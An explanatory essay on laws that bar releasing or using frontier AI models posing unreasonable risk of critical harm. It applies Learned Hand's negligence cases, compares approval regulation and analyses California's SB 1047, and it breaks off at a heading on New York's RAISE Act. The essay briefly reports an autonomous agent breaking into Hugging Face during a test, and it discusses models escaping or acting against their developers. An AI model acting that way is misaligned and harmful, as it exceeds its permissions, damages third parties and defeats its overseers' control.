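# Laws against releasing or using frontier AI models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm

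## What a deployment ban is and where the idea of unreasonable risk comes from

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more computing power than a legal threshold, usually 10^26 operations. A company that has trained one can release it to anyone who wants it, or make a restricted release, to selected users or with some capabilities blocked. It can also keep the model in-house and use it for its own research and programming, or leave it unused until the company has better safeguards or understands the model better.

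A deployment ban is a law that forbids a developer to release a frontier AI model, and in some versions to use it, if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or comparably serious damage. California's legislature passed such a ban in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed one in 2025, but the state removed it before it took effect. The phrase "unreasonable risk" comes from negligence law, where courts have long used it to judge accidents. Much of the difficulty of a deployment ban comes from applying the phrase to a decision that has not yet hurt anyone.

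### Four kinds of rule

Under a deployment ban, the statute sets the standard and the developer applies it. No official has to approve a model before release. If a public authority later thinks the developer judged wrongly, it can go to court.

Approval regulation reverses the default by barring release until a regulator agrees. A duty to publish and follow one's own rules is much lighter. The developer writes a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and how it decides on release, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework. The developer largely decides how strict the framework is. A government power to stop a model applies only when an official uses it, typically after finding imminent danger. Legislators can combine these approaches. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft that would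 pair a general duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block unsafe models.

As of December 2026, only the duty to publish and follow one's own rules is firmly established in American statute. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. None of the three contains a deployment ban. The European Union comes closest to one, through a code of practice whose signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risk acceptable. No American statute requires government approval of a model, but approval exists in practice. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a government review of frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces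 AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The review is voluntary, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), think that a pending bill to require approval would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Congress has not enacted a power to stop an AI model, but the government has improvised one. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic disabled two models after an order to suspend access by any foreign national. The order was never made public, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) traces it, as a best guess, to the 2018 statute on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

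### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Negligence law makes people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. The test is reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The law requires people to avoid only unreasonable risk, because hardly anyone could drive a car or run a harbour if they had to avoid all risk. Courts therefore need a way to tell which risks are unreasonable.

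The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), which Judge Learned Hand wrote for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C was moored in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew, working on the neighbouring barges, adjusted the Anna C's lines and left them too weak. The barge broke loose with five others and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it below the waterline. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was on board to tell them it was leaking. The barge sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

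Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out the precaution is liable if

B < P × L

People have a duty to take a precaution when its burden is less than the harm they should expect without it. A risk is unreasonable when someone takes it even though such a precaution was available.

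Other parts of Hand's opinion also matter for AI. The probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L) vary with place and time, so an absence that is harmless on a calm day may be careless before a storm or in a crowded harbour. The burden of the precaution (B) includes more than money, and Hand accepted that a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. The court also counted only the losses that the bargee could have prevented. His presence would not have stopped the barges from breaking away, so his absence did not reduce what the owner could recover for the propeller damage. It did reduce what the owner could recover for the sinking, which the bargee could have prevented. Strictly, then, the comparison is between the burden and the part of the expected loss that the precaution removes. If a precaution lowers the probability from P₀ to P₁, the developer or bargeowner has a duty to take it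 when B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He offered the algebra to make the idea clearer, then decided the case on the short January days, the wartime traffic and the bargee's unexcused absence.

Reasonable care is also limited by what lawyers call foreseeability, meaning that nobody has to guard against a danger no sensible person would have expected. Hand thought it "not beyond reasonable expectation" that men working in such haste might do the job badly, so the owner should have foreseen someone else's carelessness. Many of the harms that deployment bans address also involve another person's actions, such as those of a user who wants help with a biological weapon, and negligence law does not automatically excuse the party who made the harm possible. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar principle in nuclear power,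 where an operator with inadequate security stays liable for what third parties do.

For a frontier model, L is the critical harm and P is the probability that releasing the model in this form leads to it. B is the burden of the precaution, which may be another month of testing or a filter that refuses some harmless requests along with dangerous ones. If the precaution is to withhold the model, B includes everything users would have gained from it. On this reading, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the burden of reducing it as well as its size. A small risk can be unreasonable if an easy safeguard would have removed it, and a larger one may be defensible if every way of reducing it would impose a burden greater than the harm it prevents. A legislature that wants a fixed limit on risk, regardless of the benefits, needs to use different wording.

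### Why following the industry is not enough

A developer accused of carelessness will probably reply that it did what its competitors do. American courts give this defense some weight but do not treat it as conclusive. The usual authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, an earlier opinion by the same judge, Hand (1932).

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, set out from Virginia for New York, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, but a gale caught them off New Jersey and each lost a barge. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast forecasts of rising winds twice a day, and four other tows had put in at the breakwater, at least some of them because they had heard one. The masters of the Montrose and the Hooper heard no forecast because the only radio receivers on board were their own private sets, which did not work.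 Only one towing line on that coast routinely equipped its tugs with receivers.

Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. An adequate radio set cost little and gave great protection to a string of heavy barges that could not manoeuvre out of trouble. Hand later expressed the same reasoning as an algebraic formula. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of prudence, but that a whole trade may lag behind: "It never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages."

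Hand found "no custom at all" about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not, and the formal ground of liability was that a tug without a working set was unseaworthy. Writers on AI sometimes overstate what the court did. Kierans and colleagues, for example, describe a case in which going without a radio was common practice and the court overrode the custom. Hand's remarks about a lagging trade went further than the dispute required, but they have lasted because their point is hard to deny. If custom were conclusive, companies in an industry could lower their legal duties by all being careless.

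The decision could affect the small frontier AI industry in two ways. A developer cannot defend a weak safeguard just by showing that its few rivals use the same one. And when some firms thought a precaution necessary, Hand was willing to say that they were right and the others too slack, so one cautious developer can raise what a court expects of the rest. Voluntary promises may have a similar effect. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on safety controls and audits. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Kierans and colleagues make the same argument about the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But firms may promise less if they expect courts to hold their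 best practice against them.

### What changes when the test comes first

In both of Hand's cases, a barge had already sunk. The judges knew how it sank and which precaution would have saved it or kept it out of the storm. In *The T.J. Hooper* they had something like a controlled comparison, because other masters had faced the same weather and taken shelter. The master of the Montrose testified that he would have done the same if he had received a report of the coming weather. Hand remarked that courts seldom get such good evidence.

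A deployment ban requires the same judgement without any of this. The developer has to imagine the ways its model might contribute to a catastrophe and estimate how far each safeguard would block them. It can draw on tests of what the model can do, attempts to break the safeguards, and expert opinion. Kierans and colleagues suggest borrowing the safety case from nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, worked through scenario by scenario, that a system is safe enough to operate. It would organise the developer's reasoning but could not supply the missing accident record.

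The probabilities are a harder problem. As Hand observed, every vessel occasionally breaks from her moorings, so people who work in a harbour have a rough sense of P. Nobody has that for critical harm from AI. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), noted in November that the incidents leading AI companies had disclosed included no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. That is evidence against large values of P, but it is almost no help in choosing among small ones, which are the values in dispute. Under the formula, if one assessor puts the probability at P and another at k × P, then for the same L the second will demand precautions up to k times as costly. When L is as large as a mass-casualty event, a disagreement over a very small probability can determine whether the developer may release the model at all.

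A developer applying a deployment ban needs the probability that a single model, released in a particular way, will cause critical harm. Public statements about AI risk are little help with this. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), but that is a guess about the whole technology.

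Under a ban of this kind, a developer must first judge for itself whether a risk is unreasonable, and a court may review that judgement later. The tug master was in the same position when he decided whether to shelter, but he could have looked to earlier cases. Even those would have given him limited guidance. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand went through thirteen earlier decisions on absent bargees, the oldest from 1843, and concluded that they yielded no general rule. Frontier developers have no such body of cases on catastrophic risk. They also know far more about their models than any outsider does, and they compete with one another to release them. Kierans and colleagues complain that safety claims are checked largely by the companies themselves or by evaluators they hire. A court would often be reviewing an interested party's judgement using evidence which that party had collected.

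None of this shows that the law should wait for an injury. Liability after the event deters a company only up to what it can pay, and the harms at issue could exceed that many times over. The same problem arises in nuclear power, where US law has since 1957 capped the industry's liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to it, even though the damage could be greater. The uncertainty about P and L also exists without a ban. A developer that releases a model has taken a view on both whether or not a statute requires it to, and a ban mainly changes whether it must be able to defend that view.

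### Approval by a regulator as the alternative

If the problem is that developers are the first to judge the risk of their own models, one remedy is to have someone else judge it first. The history of American drug law shows why a legislature might prefer that. In 1937 the drug maker S.E. Massengill's control laboratory tested the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, and cleared it. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report, proposes the same approach for frontier AI. It opens with this episode but bases its proposal mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft.

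Under the scheme, a developer planning a training run above a high computing threshold must first apply for authorisation, with estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress and proof of security measures. During training, the regulator lists specific requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card listing the conditions of lawful release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

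This approach has clear advantages. An outsider with access to the evidence makes the decision, and a developer learns what it has to show before it commits to a launch. The regulator would also have few companies to monitor, because few can afford to train such models. But the report also describes obstacles. Somebody has to write a list of requirements that guarantees a model is ready, and somebody has to devise experiments that demonstrate each requirement is met. Both tasks involve deciding what counts as unreasonable risk, and an AI regulator would start with much less experience of failures than aircraft regulators have. Approval also takes time and requires expert staff, and a computing threshold may cover models that are safe.

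It also matters whether a product is allowed or banned if the regulator does nothing. The 1938 drug law gave the regulator only 60 days to refuse a new drug, a limit that Congress extended to 180 days in 1962. A regulator has much less control if it must object by a deadline than if products stay banned until it approves them.

### Why internal use matters

Some of the gravest risks can arise when a company uses its own model internally, without releasing it. All the rules described so far could apply to release alone, which would make sense if the only worry were what outsiders will do with a model.

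The simplest way an unreleased model can cause harm is through theft. A trained model's files exist as soon as training ends, and a thief who copies them gets the model's capabilities without the safeguards the developer would have applied to a public version. *Certified Safe* gives this as a main reason to regulate from early development onwards. Another risk is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can no longer control it. Kierans and colleagues stress that this can happen during development, and that a model used inside the company may have wider permissions than any customer would give it.

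AI-run research is the least familiar of these risks. A developer may use its best model for long periods to speed up its own research, with each model helping to build the next and people checking less and less of the work. Kierans and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Stix and others, worry that outside regulators would see none of this work. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that the reasons for their behavior are getting harder to understand.

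A law that covers only release misses all of this, and it may make matters slightly worse. A developer that concludes its model is too dangerous to release can comply and still use the model every day, perhaps with fewer restrictions than customers would have had.

The reasons for leaving internal use out of a ban are mostly practical. Regulators cannot easily see it, and a developer has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a ban on every use would forbid the tests the ban depends on. Drafters therefore tend to exempt testing, but that exemption can leave out serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful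 systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Extending such a bill to internal use would bring in unreleased models but still leave out incidents that begin in testing, if internal use means, as it commonly does, work other than training and testing the model.

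## California's SB 1047: the ban that was vetoed in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The legislature amended the bill ten times, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), and passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have barred a developer from releasing a frontier model, or putting it to ordinary use, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

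### Which models and which harms

The bill called a frontier model a "covered model" and defined it as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The cost was to be the developer's reasonable estimate, based on average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would have become the new model's developer. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have reset the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. In mid-2024 the law firm Foley (2024) knew of no model large enough to qualify. It estimated that the largest training run up to then, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about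 half the computing threshold.

The ban also applied to "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies of a covered model, and copies that someone had combined with other software or altered by means other than fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out any copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less, even one fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. This was probably a drafting mistake. The June draft had no such cost condition, and an unsigned explanatory document, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally, but a developer could still have argued for the literal reading.

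Critical harm meant any of these, if a covered model or derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
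- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill never put a number on "mass casualties".

One of the harms the bill excluded was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Earlier drafts had gone further and counted a harm only if it would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. In its June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The exclusion in the final bill covered only information, and the other source had to be something "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". Without that condition, each dangerous release would have made the next one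 easier to defend, because a developer could have shown that a rival's frontier model gave out the same instructions.

A second exclusion covers harm done by a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially add to what that software could do. The third covers harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model neither caused nor materially enabled. According to the *Summary*, judges applying the third exclusion would often ask whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. Answering that could involve some of the comparisons with rival models that the first exclusion rules out, and the bill does not specify which exclusion should prevail.

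### What the ban's words covered

The ban, section 22603(c), is one sentence, and the bill does not define its central phrase, "unreasonable risk". The *Summary* calls this an extremely common legal standard, meaning a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which is circular. A court would have had to turn to negligence law and the kind of weighing that Hand described.

The bill listed four considerations for judging a developer's conduct, but it attached them to the duty of reasonable care, not to the ban. The difference could matter if a developer installed every safeguard that a careful company would use and the model could still help a small group make a biological weapon. The developer would have taken reasonable care over its safeguards, but releasing the model might still be unreasonable. The ban would have covered that case, where the only precaution left was to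 withhold the model.

The risk also had to be that the model "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm, whereas the June draft used "can cause or enable". Changing "can" to "will" made the risk depend less on the model's capabilities alone and more on who gets access, whether the safeguards hold and whether anyone is likely to try. Developers therefore got more credit for restricting access. Adding "materially" also made the test stricter, presumably to exclude trivial help such as correcting the grammar of an attacker's notes. Solving a production problem that the attacker could not solve would still count.

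A developer could have broken the ban by making a model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". Releasing a model to only a few paying customers would still have counted as commercial use, although the limit might have lowered the risk enough to comply. "Foreseeably public" seems aimed at releases that start out private. A developer that gave a model's files to a loose group of outside researchers, knowing that someone would probably post them online, could not have called the release private.

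### How the ban reached internal use

A developer could also have broken the ban without releasing the model. While the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have used the model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, or to compliance with the law. This would have ruled out nearly everything a company would want a finished model for, such as writing code for its products. It probably would have ruled out using the model to design or train its successor too, because the exemption is for training and evaluating "the covered model", and the successor is a different one. Because of the word "exclusively", the company also could not have used the model for ordinary work and justified it by treating the results as test data.

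Foley read the bill differently, pointing out that it restricted commercial and public use but didn't mention private or not-for-profit use, so its effect on companies using in-house models was unclear. That was a fair reading of the July 3 version, which applied the ban to using a model "commercially or publicly". A company that used a model for its own research was not using it publicly, and it was debatable whether it was using it commercially. By the August 22 version, which LegiPlex shows, the legislature had replaced the list of banned uses with a list of allowed ones. This removed Foley's doubt, because a developer's in-house use now fell under the ban unless it fit the exemption.

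The bill would have required annual audits even for a model used only inside the company, but some of its other supporting duties were weaker for such a model. A developer would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first putting a model to non-exempt use, including internal use. It would have had to repeat the statement each year only if the model was in commercial or public use, or available for it. The bill also based how long a developer must keep its test records on the period of commercial or public availability, so the requirement is unclear for a model that nobody outside the company ever used.

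The testing exemption raises a problem when an incident begins during a test, as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did. SB 1047 partly addressed this by exempting only "reasonable" evaluation, which might not have included a test that exposed outsiders to serious danger. The bill would also have placed several duties on developers before training began, and those would have continued to apply during tests. Developers would have had to report a safety incident, such as a model's escape or a critical failure of its controls, within 72 hours, whether or not the model was in use.

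### What a developer had to do before use or release

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's version of a frontier AI framework. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, a testing procedure, and the conditions for a full shutdown. The testing procedure had to address what others might later do to the model, such as giving it new tools or removing its safeguards, and whether the model could help create another dangerous one. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance and publish the protocol,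 with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information.

Before any release or non-exempt use, the developer had four further tasks:

1. Assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.
2. Record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure.
3. Take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place.
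4. Take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm from them, back to the model.

The first task was to assess a model's capability, whereas the ban depended on the risk of using or releasing it, so a model could fail the assessment and still be lawful to release. For example, a model that knows enough biology to help a weapon-maker is reasonably capable of enabling a critical harm, but the risk of release may still be reasonable if the developer's filters and account checks make such help very unlikely. The developer's records had to cover the tests used in the capability assessment, so someone else could check that part of the reasoning. The bill did not require equally detailed records of how the developer moved from capability to risk, the step that involves the most judgement. The protocol and the compliance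 statement covered some of that step. In the statement, a senior officer had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough.

The final bill would have required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted report. The audit was not a condition of release. The June draft would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The final bill dropped this requirement, which was a form of approval regulation with private firms as the approvers.

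### Enforcement before and after harm

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation. From January 2026, the main civil penalty would have applied to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just above the bill's cost threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The first figure is one-fiftieth of the $500 million in damage that counted as a critical harm. The other remedies, which included damages, punitive damages and court orders, were a greater threat to developers. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers, and let courts disregard corporate structures that a company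 had set up to avoid paying.

Sources disagree on whether the Attorney General could have acted before anyone was hurt. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says an amendment requested by Anthropic greatly weakened the bill by letting the state sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The final text supports a broader power. It requires harm or imminent risk only in the paragraph on the main penalty, and even there the harm need not be critical. A separate paragraph allows "injunctive or declaratory relief" with no such condition. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, so on this reading the Attorney General could have asked a judge to halt a release because the risk was unreasonable, even if the danger was not yet imminent. The *Summary* divides the remedies the same way, limiting fines to cases of harm or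 imminent risk and listing injunctions separately.

In earlier drafts, according to the Assembly committee's June analysis, the Attorney General could seek orders to delete or shut down a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat, while the civil penalty had no such stated limit. The final bill made it harder to fine developers before harm occurred but, at least on paper, easier to stop them.

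The Attorney General would have had difficulty using this power in time, because the bill did not require developers to announce releases in advance and allowed them to submit the compliance statement up to 30 days after a release. Until then, the Attorney General would have had to rely on the published protocol, any incident reports, and whatever employees chose to disclose. The bill would have protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law. A late injunction would still have been useful for a model running on the developer's own servers, since the developer could switch it off, but a court order cannot recall copies of a model whose files have been published.

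### How the standard changed between February and August

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), relied on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability or coming close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A developer that could rule this out certified so under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to adopt the safeguards and refrain from training while an unreasonable risk remained.

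A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), replied that the coalition had misread the bill. According to the analysis, a developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination. Most probably could not, but they could still train the model with the safeguards in place. The reply was correct, but it also meant that the bill's most demanding test would mainly have offered an exemption that few developers could use.

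Later in the spring the drafters renamed the exemption a "limited duty exemption" and softened its test. A developer had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability. Under the bill, this did not mean full or practical certainty. In June the Assembly committee proposed abolishing the exemption and requiring every developer of a covered model to have a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. Developers would no longer be able to certify themselves out of the duties, but they could rely on safeguards instead of having to show that their models lacked dangerous capabilities.

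The same amendments turned the restriction on release into a clear ban. The earlier text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained. After checking a dictionary, the committee concluded that this arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release the model, so it substituted "shall not". It also deleted the separate rule against starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The amended bill would have allowed a developer to train such a model as long as the developer did not then use or release it.

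By August 22, the bill required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". The earlier standard would have required a developer to have grounds for confidence that its model was acceptably safe. After the change, a developer could have met its duty by acting as a careful company would, even if its confidence was modest. Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but its legal requirements more certain, because courts have applied reasonable care for centuries. The final bill also no longer exposed developers to perjury charges, and left false statements to ordinary civil liability.

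The ban changed as well, as the versions in the table show.

| Version | What the developer had to show | What the ban covered | The risk that triggered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | That it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability; otherwise it took on the safety duties and the ban | Starting commercial, public or widespread use | Someone "may be able to use" the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm |
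| June | That its protocol gave reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Commercial or public use, or making the model available for it | The model "can cause or enable" critical harm |
| August | That its protocol met the duty of reasonable care | Any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance; making the model available for commercial, public or foreseeably public use | The model "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |

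Over the summer, amendments widened the ban to cover more of what a developer might do with a model, but required a stronger link between the model and the harm. Every version kept the words "unreasonable risk". The change to a reasonable care standard made the surrounding duties easier to meet, but the bill still barred developers from releasing a model whose remaining risk was unreasonable.

### The objection that safety cannot be proved

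Opponents said developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could lead to catastrophe. In a letter, a group of Caltech researchers called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed, but replied that the bill had never required it. When the researchers wrote, the standard was reasonable assurance, which was expressly defined as not requiring certainty. Brookings suspected that the misreading helped get the reasonable assurance standard removed.

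Brookings was right about the text, but its reply does not fully answer a weaker form of the objection. It is much harder for a test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one, because a better prompt or a new tool may bring the ability out later. Brookings acknowledged that these abilities are hard to draw out completely and that methods for doing so were still developing. The February draft referred to excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability, which came close to requiring what tests cannot provide. The final bill instead required a judgement about risk under uncertainty, and in a civil case the Attorney General would ordinarily have had to persuade the court that the judgement was wrong.

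Supporters could also point out that the companies already said they made such judgements. In 2023 seven of them promised the White House that they would test their systems before release. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that his company had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before making it public. These statements show that testing before release was practical, but not that the results could settle a dispute over a small probability of mass casualties. A company that misjudged that probability in good faith would still have faced legal risk. Whether that is unfair depends on who would otherwise bear the consequences when a developer cannot tell whether its model is dangerous, and without a ban it is largely the public.

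### The objection that the standard is vague

The Senate Judiciary Committee shared some of the opponents' concerns. In its analysis, the committee called the language "arguably overly vague" and noted that many of the bill's definitions and standards relied on reasonableness, a common concept in negligence law. It said developers needed clear direction and prosecutors needed something concrete to enforce. The business coalition objected in particular to a duty to follow "industry best practices" that nobody had yet defined, and wanted the legislature to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute finished its work on standards.

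Wiener answered that the field was changing too fast for anyone to specify all the appropriate guidelines in advance. A fixed list of tests would have been clearer, but it would soon have become outdated as models improved, and developers could have trained their models to pass. Precise numbers do not always make a standard easier to apply either. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, objected that the $500 million damage threshold would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. The threshold is one of the most precise terms in the bill, but a developer would struggle to tell whether a model's hacking skills could lead to $400 million of damage or $600 million.

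Under the final version, a court judging reasonable care could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive". For the comparison with other developers, this matches Hand's position in *The T.J. Hooper*. Developers also had to consider industry practice and official guidance, whereas the first draft had required them to incorporate or implement all of it. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved annual state guidance on preventing unreasonable risks.

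However, penalties could have applied from January 2026, while the first state guidance was not due until January 2027. For up to a year, developers might have had to apply the standard with no official explanation of what it required. The vagueness objection is strongest for this period. Guidance and a few court decisions would have reduced the problem, but they could only have begun to accumulate once a law was in force.

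### Open-weight models and what others do with them

The ban would have most affected developers that release open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can freely download, run and alter. It would have forbidden releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause a critical harm. People who download open-weight models make derivatives, so a developer would have had to consider what strangers would do to its model after losing control of it.

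The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, rather than with a developer that could not foresee or block every misuse. The Assembly committee worried that the bill shifted responsibility to someone else only if that person fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that made a model covered in the first place, when much less can change how a model behaves. Working from leaked and possibly unreliable figures, the committee put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to shift after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of that training data. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against every amount of fine-tuning between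 that level and the bill's threshold, and it responded by letting regulators adjust the thresholds from 2027.

Supporters could reasonably reply that developers can foresee the removal of safeguards. Brookings reported that committed individuals could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knows this should give those safeguards little weight when it estimates the risk. It also cannot undo an open release, which is a reason to take more care before making one. The ban would have held developers responsible for users' actions only if the harm was critical, the release had materially contributed to it, and the risk had been unreasonable at the outset.

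Opponents had a weaker case against the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, claimed that this "kill switch" would end open-source AI, since nobody can switch off a model that others have downloaded. Brookings found that the bill's June wording was ambiguous enough to explain some of the confusion. The final text applied the requirement only to models and copies that the developer controlled.

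Even so, the ban would probably have stopped developers from publishing the weights of some models that they could have released with restricted access. Suppose two developers train equally capable models that could help with a biological weapon. One offers its model through its own servers, where it can filter requests and close suspicious accounts, so it may be able to reduce the risk to a reasonable level. The other wants to publish the weights, and few of the precautions it could take would still work after release. Under negligence law, the benefits of open models would also count, including research that outsiders cannot do on a company's servers. For most models those benefits could justify publishing the weights, but this is less likely when the release could lead to mass casualties and a restricted release would preserve many of the benefits. Brookings noted that existing negligence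 law might already reach the same result, in which case the bill would have changed less for open-weight developers than either side supposed.

### The veto

According to Foley, Newsom objected to which models the bill covered. The business coalition had been making a similar complaint since the spring. It argued that the bill wrongly equated a model's size with its risk. Because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one, the coalition said, the rules would burden large but responsible models and miss small malicious ones. It also expected any threshold based on computing power to be obsolete within a year.

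Wiener and his supporters had defended the bill's size thresholds before the veto. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, Wiener argued that the computing threshold was a sign of when to start testing. He said a model's average performance rises fairly predictably with the computing power used to train it, though performance on a single task is harder to predict. Tests of the largest models, at around 10^25 operations, had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so he thought it prudent to test anything ten times larger before release. Brookings added that the cost threshold was meant to spare startups and academics. The bill used size only to decide which developers had to make an assessment, and whether they could release a model depended on the risk they found.

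That answers the complaint that the bill treated large models as dangerous in themselves, but not the complaint about small models. SB 1047 would have let a developer release any model that fell below either threshold, whatever the risk, and the gap would have grown as computing became cheaper. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had conceded that if the cost of training a 10^26 model fell below $100 million, and such models proved dangerous, the legislature would have to change the law, since regulators could not lower the dollar threshold. A governor worried about coverage could have treated this as a reason to amend the bill or to sign it as a first step. After the veto, California instead passed SB 53, which has no deployment ban.

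## New York's RAISE Act: the ban that was passed in 2025 and then removed

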